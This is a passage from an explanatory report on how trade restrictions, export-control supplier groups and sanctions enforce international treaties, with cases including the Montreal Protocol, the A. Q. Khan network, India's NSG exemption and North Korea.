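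Nordhaus used a computer model of the world's main economies to look for stable groups, in which no member would gain by leaving and no outsider by joining. Without a tariff, the only stable groups cut emissions very little. With a small tariff, a large group that made deep cuts could be stable. He tried carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a tonne and tariffs up to 10%, and depending on the combination, all, some or none of the countries joined. Tariffs worked much better at modest carbon prices than at high ones, where a country can save more by not cutting emissions than it would lose to the tariff.

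Much depends on an assumption about how outsiders respond. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, point out that in Nordhaus's model every country has agreed beforehand not to retaliate against the club. They consider such a promise hard to believe, since fear of retaliation is what keeps tariffs low in the first place. In their own model without retaliation, four outcomes are possible, depending on the size of the gains from trade:

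- nobody joins;
- some states join and the rest free-ride;
- everybody joins;
- either everybody or nobody joins, depending on what each expects of the others.

With retaliation, only two cases remain. In one, no government joins. In the other, either all governments join or none do, and even then joining is the riskier choice for a government that is unsure what the others will do.

In 2012 the European Union planned to charge international flights for their carbon emissions, but postponed the measure after 26 countries, including China, Russia and the United States, threatened to retaliate.

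Barrett and Dannenberg also ran a laboratory experiment in which participants voted on whether to link trade to a common good. In one version, a single vote was enough to impose the link on everybody. In the other, the link took effect only if a majority large enough to pass the tipping point voted for it. Groups attempted the link more often under the first rule, but it succeeded more often under the second, and the second rule also left groups better off. Laboratory volunteers are a poor substitute for governments, but the finding supports the Montreal approach of waiting for enough ratifications.

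*Two Margins of Climate Cooperation* (2025) compares trade sanctions on outsiders with closer economic links among members. It finds that sanctions cut emissions further but leave the world with a lower total payoff, even before the cost of enforcement. A threat that never has to be carried out avoids most of that loss. In *How to Enforce Climate Agreements with Trade Measures*, Barrett, Kaufman and Stiglitz (2024) favour narrower agreements, each covering one sector and tied to trade in that sector's goods, where members have more reason to apply the restriction.

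### How quickly the two treaties filled

Twenty-four countries negotiated the Montreal Protocol in 1987, according to *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy*. DeSombre (2000), in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, counted 170 parties, and by 2009 every UN member had joined. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) reports that no state has ever withdrawn. The CWC had 87 parties when it took effect in April 1997 and reached its present 193 in 2018. Both treaties took about two decades after taking effect to reach all or nearly all states.

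High membership alone is little evidence of what trade rules achieve. The BWC has nearly as many parties as the CWC without any special ban on trade with non-parties, though it took half a century to reach that number. The 1985 ozone convention that preceded the Montreal Protocol has 198 parties, but it mainly commits them to research, and states will join almost any agreement that requires little of them. The Montreal Protocol is a better test because it required every member to give up a useful group of chemicals.

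The best statistical evidence comes from states' ratification dates. Wagner (2016), in *Estimating strategic models of international treaty formation*, modelled ratification as a game in which each government decides every year whether to join, and used the dates to estimate whether one state's entry sped up or delayed the others'. Barrett and Dannenberg report that early ratifications led other states to ratify, and attribute this to the trade restriction. The tipping model predicts this pattern, but early members could also have drawn in others by enlarging the market for substitutes or by showing that the change was affordable.

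Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman (2022), in *Strengthening International Environmental Agreements through Trade Policy*, found that countries that opened up to trade ratified the Protocol's later amendments faster. This gives some support to the idea that states with more trade at stake are more sensitive to losing it, although governments that favour open trade may also be more willing to join treaties in general.

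A rival explanation for the Montreal Protocol's success is that substitutes were cheap and the agreement was a good bargain. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* points to available replacements for CFCs, agreement among scientists, and benefits that exceeded costs for most countries, by enough for some influential states to act alone. In the model's terms, *c* was small and *b* large. *Learning from the Montreal Protocol to improve the global governance* (Nanyangwe-Moyo, Fezza and colleagues, 2024) credits equity, flexibility and accountability. Barrett himself calls the starting conditions unusually favourable, because the companies that made CFCs were also best placed to sell the replacements.

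Barrett nevertheless regards the trade restriction as the main incentive, and says the threat was enough and parties never had to impose it. This oversimplifies somewhat. The import ban applied from January 1990, when many states were still outside, so it was already law for members and no longer just a threat. China and India, with large populations about to buy their first refrigerators, joined only once they were offered money. The trade rules probably sped up accession and discouraged firms from relocating, while the fund brought in the large developing countries. Nobody has measured the two effects separately.

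Withdrawals also suggest that trade restrictions help keep states in an agreement. *How the Montreal Protocol Saved the World* records that the United States left the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change, which has no trade rule, on 27 January 2026. A state that left the Montreal Protocol would lose its trade in the controlled substances with every other country. But cutting carbon emissions also costs much more than replacing CFCs, which gives governments a stronger reason to leave the Paris Agreement.

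### Why Egypt, Israel and North Korea stayed outside the CWC

The CWC's trade rules have applied in full for 26 years, and these three governments still have not joined. The inequality suggests why. Their reasons for staying out concern national security, so *c* is very large, while *t* is the value of trade in a limited list of chemicals, many of which have substitutes. If *c* were 1,000 and *b* and *t* were each 1, a state would stay out even if the agreement had 193 members, since membership would be worth only 194.

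Israel probably has the most trade to lose, because it has a sizeable chemical industry. But Schedule 3 chemicals, which make up most of the commercial volume, remain available with a certificate. Israeli officials have cited neighbouring states' chemical weapons as a reason for not joining, and many analysts think that Israel also wants to keep international inspectors away from its nuclear sites. Egypt would give up its main bargaining position on Israel's nuclear weapons by joining. For both states, these concerns far outweigh the loss of a few chemical imports.

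North Korea is believed to hold a large chemical arsenal, which South Korea's defence ministry has estimated at 2,500 to 5,000 tonnes. Sanctions have already cut off most of its legal trade, so the restrictions in the Chemical Weapons Convention cut off very little more. Syria also stayed outside the convention for thirteen years after the ban on trading Schedule 2 chemicals with non-parties took effect, and joined in 2013 under the threat of American air strikes.

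Trade restrictions therefore seem to work best on states that are undecided or that stay out mainly to save money. They work poorly against a government that wants the weapon itself, unless the members extend them to goods that matter to its whole economy. Broader restrictions would also cost the members more, which makes them harder to agree on and maintain.

### The objection from trade law

Most states belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose main agreement on goods is the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). Article I of the GATT requires members to treat one another equally, and Article XI prohibits most import and export bans. A ban that applies only to countries outside another treaty appears to break both rules if those countries are WTO members, as Egypt and Israel are but North Korea and South Sudan are not.

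The usual defense of such restrictions relies on the exceptions in GATT Article XX, which allows measures that are necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health, or that relate to the conservation of exhaustible natural resources. A government using these exceptions must not discriminate arbitrarily between countries where the same conditions prevail, or use them to disguise protectionism. The Montreal Protocol's trade bans fit fairly well, because members restrict their own use of the same substances and the protocol's Article 4 exempts any outsider that meets the same standard.

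A dispute over shrimp shows how much that exemption matters. The United States had banned shrimp from countries that did not protect sea turtles when fishing. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted the ban's purpose but found its application unfair, partly because American officials insisted on essentially the same programme everywhere and had negotiated seriously with only some exporting countries. In 2001 it accepted a revised version that let other countries use different methods if they were comparably effective. Barrett and Dannenberg infer from past rulings that the WTO would view measures agreed among many states more favourably than unilateral ones, though they call its position ambiguous.

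Article XXI, the security exception, lets a government take action that it considers necessary for its essential security interests in matters such as nuclear materials, arms traffic, war or another "emergency in international relations". It also protects measures taken under the UN Charter to maintain peace. A ban on selling nerve agents is easy to defend on this basis, but the exception less clearly covers the CWC's ban on selling an ink ingredient to a civilian firm in peacetime. A government defending that ban might do better to rely on the health exception in Article XX. In 2019, a WTO panel ruled in a case between Ukraine and Russia that a government cannot put its actions beyond review simply by declaring an emergency.

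No government has brought a WTO case against the trade rules of either treaty. The WTO's guide *Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol on protecting the ozone layer* describes the ozone rules as part of ordinary licensing practice. Nordhaus's uniform tariff would be much harder to defend under WTO rules, because it would fall on goods unrelated to carbon, and it would probably require a change in those rules. Import bans on AI services would come under the WTO's separate agreement on services, which has similar exceptions.

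A legal exception does not answer Barrett's further objection about who decides what a country ought to do and how severely to punish it. A restriction that enforces an unfair agreement may look like coercion by the strong and provoke a trade war. The WTO could offer only limited help in such a conflict. Its Appellate Body has had too few judges to hear cases since December 2019, so a government that loses before a panel can often appeal and leave the dispute unresolved. A non-party with a large economy may well achieve more by retaliating than by bringing a WTO case.

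## Supplier groups and national export controls

Exporting states can also restrict sales without a treaty. Members of the four supplier groups agree on a list of goods and on guidelines for judging orders, and each government applies both through its own export law. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, describes these commitments as politically rather than legally binding. A member that ignores them breaks no international law unless a treaty or a Security Council resolution also covers the sale.

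### How the four groups began

India's nuclear test of 1974 used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Seven suppliers, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in London the next year and became the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). The group published guidelines in 1978 and was then inactive until 1991. It revived after evidence emerged that Iraq, a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, had bought uncontrolled industrial goods and used them to make items on the group's control list. In 1992 the members added a second list for such dual-use goods, according to the group's own history, which the IAEA circulated as *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026).

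*The Australia Group at 40* (Brockmann, 2025) traces the group's origin to a UN investigation of chemical weapons use in the Iran–Iraq war, which revealed that chemicals and equipment had come from several Western countries. Fifteen states founded the group in 1985, and it extended its controls to biological goods in 1991.

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) followed in 1987. Its members apply a presumption against exporting complete rockets and drones that can carry 500 kg for 300 km, and they judge smaller systems and most parts case by case. The Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996 covers conventional arms and general dual-use goods. It replaced COCOM, the body through which the United States and its allies had withheld technology from the Soviet bloc. According to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*, the allies wanted to remove obstacles to Russia's access to high technology after the Cold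 War, and Russia became a founding member.

### From order to licence

A fermenter is a tank for growing microbes under controlled conditions. Vaccine makers need fermenters, and so would a biological weapons programme, so the Australia Group puts certain types above a set size on its export control list. Suppose a German manufacturer receives an order for one of these from a vaccine company in Egypt.

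The manufacturer checks its fermenter against the EU's control list, which includes the Australia Group's entries. The fermenter is on the list, so the company applies to the German export control office for a licence. It attaches an end-user certificate that names the importer and the final user.

Licensing officers then weigh the order against the factors in the Australia Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015). They consider whether a tank of this size suits the vaccines the company makes, whether the buyer or a middleman has ever bought goods illegally, and how well Egypt controls its own exports. Egypt is outside both the BWC and the CWC, which would count against the order but would not decide it. Germany must refuse if it judges that the buyer intends the fermenter for a weapons programme, or that there is a significant risk of diversion.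 It should also satisfy itself that the buyer will not re-export the tank, or that Egypt would control any re-export under the same guidelines. If it cannot be satisfied of either, it should obtain a promise that nobody will re-export the tank without German consent.

Members notify each other when they refuse a licence. If Japan has refused a licence to export a fermenter to a buyer, Germany may approve the sale of a fermenter of similar performance to that buyer only after consulting Japan. This "no undercut" rule applies until Japan's refusal expires or Japan withdraws it. Germany can still approve the sale after the consultation. The rule removes a strong commercial reason to approve an order, which is that if a rival fills it instead, the refusing country loses the sale without stopping the buyer from getting the equipment.

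If the fermenter is too small for the list, the company normally needs no licence. A catch-all clause makes two exceptions. The company needs a licence if the authorities inform it that the buyer may intend to use the fermenter for weapons. If the company itself knows of such a purpose, it must tell the authorities, who decide whether to require a licence. If neither the company nor its government knows of such a purpose, the company can ship the fermenter legally. The no-undercut rule also does not apply to catch-all refusals, so if Germany refused to license an unlisted fermenter, Japan could sell one without asking Germany first.

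The NSG sets stricter conditions for goods made specially for nuclear use. The buyer's government must give formal assurances, and a non-nuclear-weapon state must accept IAEA inspection of all its nuclear activities, a condition called full-scope safeguards. The conditions for dual-use goods, such as certain vacuum pumps, are closer to those for the fermenter. According to the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of Kazakhstan* (2019), the buyer must state where and how it will use the goods and promise not to use them for nuclear explosives or in uninspected fuel-cycle plants. Wassenaar has the weakest rule on refusals, because a member that approves a sale refused by another member only has to report it afterwards, and only for some goods.

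### What the groups can ask of outsiders

These controls oblige the Egyptian company and its government only to keep the promises they make to get the fermenter. If Pakistan builds its own fermenter or buys one from another non-member, it breaks no commitment to the Australia Group. The group's members can only withhold their own goods. Brockmann counts the spread of the chemical and biotechnology industries among the group's main difficulties, and that spread gives buyers more suppliers to choose from.

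States outside a supplier group can declare that they will follow its guidelines without joining. By 2025 six states had done so for the NSG, four for the MTCR and one, Kazakhstan, for the Australia Group. The declarations bring few benefits. The NSG does not verify them or give any rights to the states that make them, and Brockmann suggests that some governments see adherence as second-class membership. Many more non-members, including Singapore and the Philippines, copy the groups' control lists into national law without making a declaration. They need some list to carry out Resolution 1540, and foreign suppliers are more willing to sell advanced goods to a country that controls its exports.

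Developing countries have long complained that the groups hold back their economies and write rules in private for states that have no vote, as NTI's *Beyond Treaties* describes. China has taken up the complaint in three UN General Assembly resolutions on the peaceful uses of technology, although it belongs to the NSG. The NSG replies that its members have refused listed goods to only a few NPT parties, and that almost all refusals concerned states with uninspected nuclear programmes. Outsiders cannot check this because the refusals are confidential. Even if the reply is accurate, it addresses the complaint about lost trade but not the one about having no vote.

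### The A. Q. Khan network

In the early 1970s, A. Q. Khan worked in the Netherlands for a subcontractor of Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company that enriches uranium in centrifuges. He returned to Pakistan in 1975 with designs and the names of suppliers. Pakistan then bought much of what it needed from European firms, often as parts that were not on export control lists. From the late 1980s, Khan and his associates used the same contacts to sell centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya.

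Libya placed the largest order, for a complete enrichment plant. Front companies in Dubai ordered its parts from workshops in several countries, received them described as harmless goods and shipped them on.

| Place | Part in the Libyan order | In the NSG in 2003? | Law and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | Designs and some equipment | No | The president pardoned Khan in 2004; parliament passed an export control act that year |
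| Dubai | Front companies and trans-shipment | No | The United Arab Emirates passed an export control law in 2007 |
| Malaysia | A factory that made centrifuge parts | No | Police cleared the factory; parliament passed a strategic trade law in 2010 |
| South Africa | A workshop that built plant equipment | Yes | Two men received suspended sentences |
| Switzerland | Engineers who advised and supplied | Yes | A court convicted three members of one family in 2012 |
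| Germany | An engineer who arranged supplies | Yes | A court convicted him in 2008 |

The Malaysian manufacturer said it made only certain components and did not know their exact end use, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Strengthening Enforcement*. This is hard to disprove when a company makes only a few of the parts and a trading firm in a third country orders them. Malaysia was an NPT party, but its law did not require a licence for the parts. Each government saw only part of the trade, and in several places that part was legal.

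The network drew on NSG members as well as places with weak controls. Three of the six jurisdictions in the table belonged to the NSG, and Khan's associates found much of their expertise there. Engineers who travel abroad to give advice also transfer technology, which customs checks for goods do not detect. The trade ended after intelligence agencies penetrated the network and the German-owned ship *BBC China* was diverted with a cargo of parts in October 2003. Libya gave up its programme two months later. The Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 in April 2004, and the NSG added its own catch-all clause the same year.

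Prosecutors had to rely on each country's existing laws. The Swiss case took eight years from the first arrest to a verdict, partly because the Swiss government had destroyed many of the files on security grounds. For a middleman weighing the risk, a suspended sentence several years later is a small penalty compared with the profit.

### Evidence that controls delay weapons programmes

Evidence of what the groups have achieved is scarce, because governments seldom publish refusals and buyers who give up leave no record. Public information therefore overrepresents failures such as Iraq and the Khan network. NTI notes that voluntary arrangements in general have few measures of success.

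One apparent success was stopping the Condor II, a ballistic missile that Argentina, Egypt and Iraq developed together in the 1980s. MTCR members cut off European technology for it, the United States pressed Argentina to stop, and the project had ended by the early 1990s. Argentina joined the MTCR in 1993. But export controls were only part of the reason the project ended, because Argentina's elected government was also short of money and wanted better relations with Washington.

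The statistical evidence is indirect. The political scientist Matthew Kroenig compared states over the second half of the twentieth century and found that states were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons if they had received sensitive nuclear help, such as enrichment technology or weapon designs. If such help speeds up a programme, withholding it should slow the programme down. But suppliers do not choose their customers at random, and a state that obtains this help may already be unusually determined to acquire weapons. The comparison also measures the help states received from other governments and does not isolate what the NSG's rules prevented.

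The physicist R. Scott Kemp doubts that supply controls can do much more against centrifuges. He argues that many states could now build simple ones with their own industrial resources, so policy has to address why a government wants nuclear weapons. Libya is a partial counterexample. It began buying from Khan in 1997 and had money and a willing supplier, but it still had no working enrichment plant in 2003. A state with more engineers would probably have built one without him. On this evidence, export controls delay a state with weak industry by years, and one with strong industry perhaps very little. Delay is still useful because governments and their plans change, but nobody has reliably measured it.

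### The exemption for India

Since 1992 the NSG's main condition for trade with outsiders had been full-scope safeguards, which India could not accept without opening its weapons programme to inspection. In July 2005 the United States and India agreed to seek civilian nuclear trade anyway. Such trade required the consent of every NSG member, which the group gave in September 2008.

India made several promises in return, which the NSG's history lists:

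- to separate its civilian nuclear facilities from its military ones and accept IAEA inspection of the civilian ones, along with an Additional Protocol;
- to continue its moratorium on nuclear tests;
- to tighten its export controls and follow the NSG's guidelines;
- to support limits on the spread of enrichment and reprocessing technology;
- to work towards a treaty that would end the production of material for weapons.

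India's plan put 14 of its 22 power reactors under inspection, and India alone would decide which future reactors counted as civilian. In exchange, members could sell it listed goods for inspected civilian facilities if they reported the approved sales to the group.

Supporters, led by the United States with France, Russia and Britain, argued that three decades of refusal had not disarmed India. They said India, unlike Pakistan, had not passed its technology to other states, and that inspectors would see more of its reactors than before. India also needed electricity that did not come from coal. American, French and Russian companies hoped to sell it reactors, and the United States government wanted a partner against China's growing power.

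Opponents objected that India would receive what other states had obtained only by giving up nuclear weapons. They also argued that importing fuel would free India's own uranium for weapons. To use invented figures, if India mines 500 tonnes of uranium a year and its power reactors need 450, it has 50 left for weapons. If it then imports 300 tonnes for the reactors, it can use 350 tonnes of its own uranium for weapons. India had not agreed to stop making weapons material, so inspecting the civilian reactors would not prevent this.

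Austria, Ireland, New Zealand and a few others asked that trade end automatically if India tested again. They gave way after heavy American lobbying and after India's foreign minister publicly reaffirmed the country's moratorium on testing. The final text provides for members to consult if necessary and leaves each to decide what to do.

India has not tested a nuclear weapon since the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) granted it an exemption, and by 2018 it had joined the other three supplier groups. It has also continued to produce material for weapons. China went on to build more reactors in Pakistan, saying that an agreement older than its NSG membership covered them, and critics think the Indian exemption made this harder to oppose. No state has left the NPT over the exemption. NSG guidelines still bar India from receiving enrichment and reprocessing technology, which they now reserve for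 NPT parties. India's application to join the NSG remains blocked because members disagree about admitting a state outside the NPT.

The opponents were probably right about the principle, but the supporters were probably right that refusal was no longer achieving much. A supplier group's conditions are promises its members make to one another, so the members can agree to waive them, and an outsider with a large enough market can persuade them to do so.

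### Russia's veto and the parallel lists

Adding an item to a control list requires every member's consent, as India's exemption did. Russia belongs to every group except the Australia Group, and since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 it has repeatedly blocked new Wassenaar controls on emerging technologies. The Wassenaar Arrangement has no procedure for expelling a member, and Russia is very unlikely to vote for its own removal. According to an analysis reported by WorldECR (2024), Russia stays for the status and to veto proposals that could harm its economic or security interests.

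From 2023, several members, including Spain, France, Britain, Canada and the United States, put some of the blocked items on their national lists. This was harder for the EU because its law gave the European Commission little scope to add goods that the groups had not agreed on, as Covington's *The EU's Strategic Use of Sanctions and Export Controls in 2026* (2026) explains. The member states worked around this limit in May 2025 by confirming that they had accepted commitments on these items outside the consensus procedure, which the Commission could then treat as a legal basis. Its first additions covered quantum computers, advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, according to Akin's *EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List* (2025).

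A second round took effect on 20 November 2026. National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026) reports that it adds more data-centre chips and chipmaking equipment to a separate series of EU-only entries, along with items such as heat-resistant ceramics and equipment for 3D-printing explosive devices. According to Mondaq's *EU Tightens Controls On Emerging Technologies* (2026), Norway, which belongs to the groups but not to the EU, copies the EU list into its own regulations and will probably adopt these additions.

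The groups still update their lists, and SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* records small changes during 2025. But many of the changes that reached the EU list in November 2026 loosened controls, with higher thresholds for industrial lasers and batteries. The clearest tightening came from the Australia Group, which Russia cannot block. It lowered the threshold for automated DNA and RNA synthesizers from chains of more than 1,500 bases to more than 500. This suggests that Russia's veto is a major obstacle to tighter controls, though not the only one. Brockmann notes that the Australia Group has had no major reform in ten years, meets at most twice a year and needs the agreement of every member.

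SIPRI points out that Wassenaar still gave governments a place to discuss the quantum, chip and 3D-printing controls they later adopted on their own. Such discussions may become harder because the US Department of Commerce reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings in March 2025, and the United States has used export controls as leverage in trade talks with China.

Parallel lists let willing states act quickly, but they lack some advantages of the groups' lists. A refusal under a national list does not automatically trigger a group's consultation rule, so governments must arrange to share refusals separately. Exporters face entries that differ from country to country, and an outsider that wants to copy the international standard must choose between versions. The groups' lists also apply to every destination, which helps members defend them as security measures. A list that a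 few allies draw up with one rival in mind is harder to defend on those grounds, and the rival can respond with its own list, as China has done with critical minerals since 2023.

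## Sanctions, interdiction and financial blacklists

Export controls stop a government's own firms from selling sensitive goods, but a state outside the agreements can still buy from other sellers. Governments have three tools for reaching those sellers and the shippers and banks that serve them. Sanctions penalise dealings with the target, interdiction stops cargo on its way, and financial blacklists make banks wary of a whole country.

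### Primary and secondary sanctions

Primary sanctions apply to people and companies under the sanctioning government's jurisdiction. An American company that violates them by selling to North Korea breaks American law. Secondary sanctions target foreigners. The United States can warn a Chinese bank that it will lose its accounts in New York if it handles North Korean payments, even payments with no American connection. The bank may be breaking no Chinese law, and because American officials cannot punish it in China, they can only close the American market to it.

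The threat of losing American business is enough to make most large firms drop the trade. Suppose a trading company earns $2 million a year from North Korea and $50 million from American customers. A 10% chance of losing the American business costs it $5 million a year on average, so it will drop the North Korean trade. A small trader on the Chinese border has no American business to lose and will probably carry on.

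Primary sanctions also cover many payments between foreign companies, which often trade with each other in dollars. Their banks usually settle dollar payments through accounts at larger banks in New York, so American law applies to those payments. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas pleaded guilty to moving money through New York for clients in Sudan, Iran and Cuba, and agreed to pay almost $9 billion.

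A US measure against one bank can deter banks it does not cover from dealing with the target country. In 2005 the US Treasury accused Banco Delta Asia, a small bank in Macau, of laundering money for North Korea and proposed to cut it off from American banks. Depositors rushed to withdraw their savings, Macau's authorities froze about $25 million in North Korean accounts, and banks in other countries stopped dealing with North Korea.

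American allies have long objected that the United States has no right to tell their firms whom to trade with. When the United States withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 and restored its sanctions, the European Union forbade European companies to comply with them. Total, Maersk and many others left Iran anyway, because they had more to lose in America.

Secondary sanctions are harder to use against firms the American economy needs. The United States has never cut off one of China's largest banks from the American financial system over North Korea, probably because the damage to American companies and markets would be enormous. Russia and China now settle most of their trade with each other in their own currencies, so those payments don't pass through banks in New York.

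### Nicholas Miller's study of sanctions threats

Sanctions that governments have imposed on nuclear programmes have a poor record. Nicholas Miller's *Stopping the Bomb* (2018) examines 22 cases in which the United States imposed sanctions on a programme already under way. The sanctions succeeded in three, according to Saunders, Coe and colleagues' *Roundtable XI-9* (2019), a set of reviews of the book. South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea were among the failures.

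Miller (2014) had already argued in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* that such counts miss most of the effect. He combined a statistical analysis of countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000 with a new data set of American nonproliferation sanctions and histories of the South Korean and Taiwanese programmes. In his account, the turning point came in the late 1970s, when Congress passed laws cutting off aid to states that acquired the technology for making weapons material. Until then, governments could reasonably doubt that the United States would punish them. After the laws passed, the more a state depended on the United States for trade, aid or security, the less likely it was to start a weapons programme. Nearly a dozen states began programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple did in the decades that followed, according to *Nicholas Miller*, a Brown University profile.

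Miller attributes the poor record to a selection effect. The governments that end up under sanctions are mostly those that had already decided they could bear them. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 governments consider building a bomb and 15 depend heavily on the United States. If the threat of sanctions is credible, those 15 never start. The other five do, and sanctions persuade one of them to stop. A researcher who looks only at imposed sanctions sees one success in five, although the policy prevented or ended 16 of the 20 programmes.

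Sanctions can still work after they are imposed if the government misjudged the risk of facing them. South Korea and Taiwan began their programmes before the American laws existed, and gave them up when the pressure turned out to be serious. Iraq and, for a time, Iran backed down after more countries joined the sanctions than either government had expected.

Reviewers of the book accept that the threat matters but dispute how much of the decline it explains. Julia Macdonald points out that the Nuclear Suppliers Group began restricting supplies in the same years, which makes the two effects hard to separate. Andrew Coe thinks Miller neglects the Soviet Union, which also worked to keep its allies from getting the bomb. Matthew Fuhrmann wonders whether the NPT explains part of the change, though he notes that the pattern holds when Miller controls for NPT membership. Dependence is also an awkward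 measure, because a country that hosts American troops has both more to lose from a quarrel with Washington and less need for its own bomb. The deterrent effect seems real for American allies and aid recipients, but its size is uncertain.

Coe also questions Miller's view that rewards work less well than sanctions. France and Pakistan expected to receive the rewards on offer whether or not they stopped, so their cases are weak evidence about rewards that depend on compliance. Petrovics (2021), in *The Right Tool*, goes further, finding in data from 1945 to 2012 that coercion often backfires while cooperative offers do better.

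A threat of sanctions also works only if a government can avoid them by complying. Miller argues in CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019) that the United States has weakened this assurance. Iraq dismantled its weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War but remained under severe sanctions. Libya gave up its programme in 2003, and eight years later the United States backed the air campaign that overthrew its leader. Iran was keeping to the 2015 deal when the United States withdrew from it. If a government expects 10 units of punishment for building the bomb and 8 even if it refrains, the threat adds only 2 units of deterrence.

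### North Korea and the ten resolutions

North Korea fits Miller's description of governments that sanctions do not deter. It had been under American sanctions since the Korean War, traded almost nothing with the United States and relied on China and the Soviet Union for aid.

In 1992 IAEA inspectors found signs that North Korea had produced more plutonium than it had declared. In the dispute that followed, North Korea first gave notice in 1993 that it would withdraw from the NPT. A 1994 agreement with the United States froze its plutonium production for eight years. That agreement collapsed after American officials accused North Korea in October 2002 of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, announced its withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003 and tested a nuclear device in October 2006.

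As a UN member, North Korea still had to obey the Security Council, which adopted ten sanctions resolutions against it between 2006 and 2017, all after nuclear tests or missile launches.

| Resolution | Trigger | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| 1718 (October 2006) | First nuclear test | Bans on trade in heavy weapons, nuclear and missile goods, and on sales of luxury goods; asset freezes |
| 1874 (June 2009) | Second test | Bans on all arms exports and most arms imports; a panel of experts |
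| 2087 and 2094 (early 2013) | Rocket launch; third test | More names on the sanctions list; limits on cash transfers and banking |
| 2270 (March 2016) | Fourth test | Limits on coal and iron exports; a ban on aviation fuel; inspection of all cargo |
| 2321 (November 2016) | Fifth test | A fixed cap on coal exports; bans on copper, nickel, silver and zinc exports |
| 2356 and 2371 (mid-2017) | Missile launches | More listed names; full bans on coal, iron, lead and seafood exports |
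| 2375 (September 2017) | Sixth test | Bans on textile exports and joint ventures; a cap on refined oil imports |
| 2397 (December 2017) | Intercontinental missile launch | Bans on food and machinery exports and on machinery and vehicle imports; a lower oil cap of 500,000 barrels a year; return of workers abroad by December 2019 |

Until 2016, UN sanctions on North Korea mainly targeted weapons and the people who made or financed them. Later Security Council resolutions covered most of the country's exports, and China, by far its largest customer, voted for all of them. North Korea's exports fell from about $2.8 billion in 2016 to less than $250 million in 2018, according to South Korean trade estimates.

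North Korea found other income. Smugglers moved coal and oil from ship to ship at sea, and many workers abroad never went home. *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), by MSMT, a group of governments that monitors the sanctions, estimates that between 35,600 and 101,280 North Koreans were still working in at least 17 countries, nearly all of them in China and Russia. They earned between $450 million and $800 million for the government in 2025, and the state took 80–90% of their wages. Russia issued student visas to disguise some of them, and some built military drones in Russian factories. The figures are rough, since the highest estimate of the number of workers is almost three times the lowest.

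Theft of digital currency brings in more. North Korean hackers stole $1.2 billion in 2024 and at least $1.65 billion in the first nine months of 2025, including $1.4 billion from a single attack on the exchange Bybit, according to Dawn's *North Korea using crypto, IT workers to dodge UN sanctions*. The US State Department later put the 2025 total above $2 billion, according to Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026).

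Together, the thefts and wages of 2025 come close to North Korea's export earnings in 2016, but this comparison overstates the recovery because launderers take a share of stolen currency, one large theft made up most of the 2025 total, and the country already had workers abroad before the sanctions. Even with money, the government still has to find someone willing to sell it banned machinery. But it clearly still has foreign currency despite the sanctions, and Russia has given it a new market for weapons, troops and labour since invading Ukraine.

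### Monitoring after the Russian veto

The Security Council's expert panel on North Korea stopped work on 30 April 2024, a month after Russia vetoed its renewal. In October 2024 eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) to continue the work outside the UN. Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) lists the MSMT's first two reports, on military cooperation with Russia and on cybercrime. The third, on workers abroad, followed in September 2026.

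The new team can publish without approval from Russia or China, and it can draw on its members' intelligence. 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT's DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025) calls the team's cybercrime report one of the most comprehensive accounts of the subject. The team's weakness is that it consists only of the United States and its allies. According to Security Council Report, some Security Council members appear to think it lacks the authority of a UN body. In 2026, the team tried to address part of this concern by sending its findings to 35 countries before publication and including substantive replies.

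North Korea called the labour report illegal and described its workers' jobs as ordinary cooperation under agreements with other states, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea denounces sanctions report as 'illegal,' calls overseas labor 'legitimate'* (2026). The next month the eleven countries and the EU welcomed new American, Australian and European sanctions over cyberattacks and overseas labour. North Korea replied that pressure would not change its position as a nuclear weapons state, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026).

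Estimates of its arsenal vary widely:

| Source | Estimate in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Rafael Grossi, head of the IAEA | "A few dozen" warheads |
| Donald Trump | 57 weapons |
| SIPRI | About 60 assembled warheads, and material for at least 30 more |
| South Korea's defence minister | 80 to 120 weapons |

DW, the German broadcaster, reported the SIPRI figures, and The Korea Times' *N. Korea typically estimated to have 80-120 nuclear weapons* (2026) gives both Trump's number and the minister's. The estimates probably differ partly because they count different things, since a country can have material for warheads it has not yet assembled. By any of these estimates, the arsenal has grown greatly since 2006.

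Sanctions have therefore failed to stop the programme. They may have slowed it, because a richer North Korea with free access to foreign machinery could have built more weapons sooner, but nobody can measure this. Millar, Lopez and colleagues (2020), in *From Crisis to Opportunity*, find that policy towards North Korea had limited success when it included economic and political incentives. That option has become harder to pursue. *Kim chce rozšíriť možnosti použitia jadrových zbraní* (24hod.sk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Kim Jong Un said nobody had the right to make his country act against its constitution, which enshrines its nuclear policy.

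### The Proliferation Security Initiative

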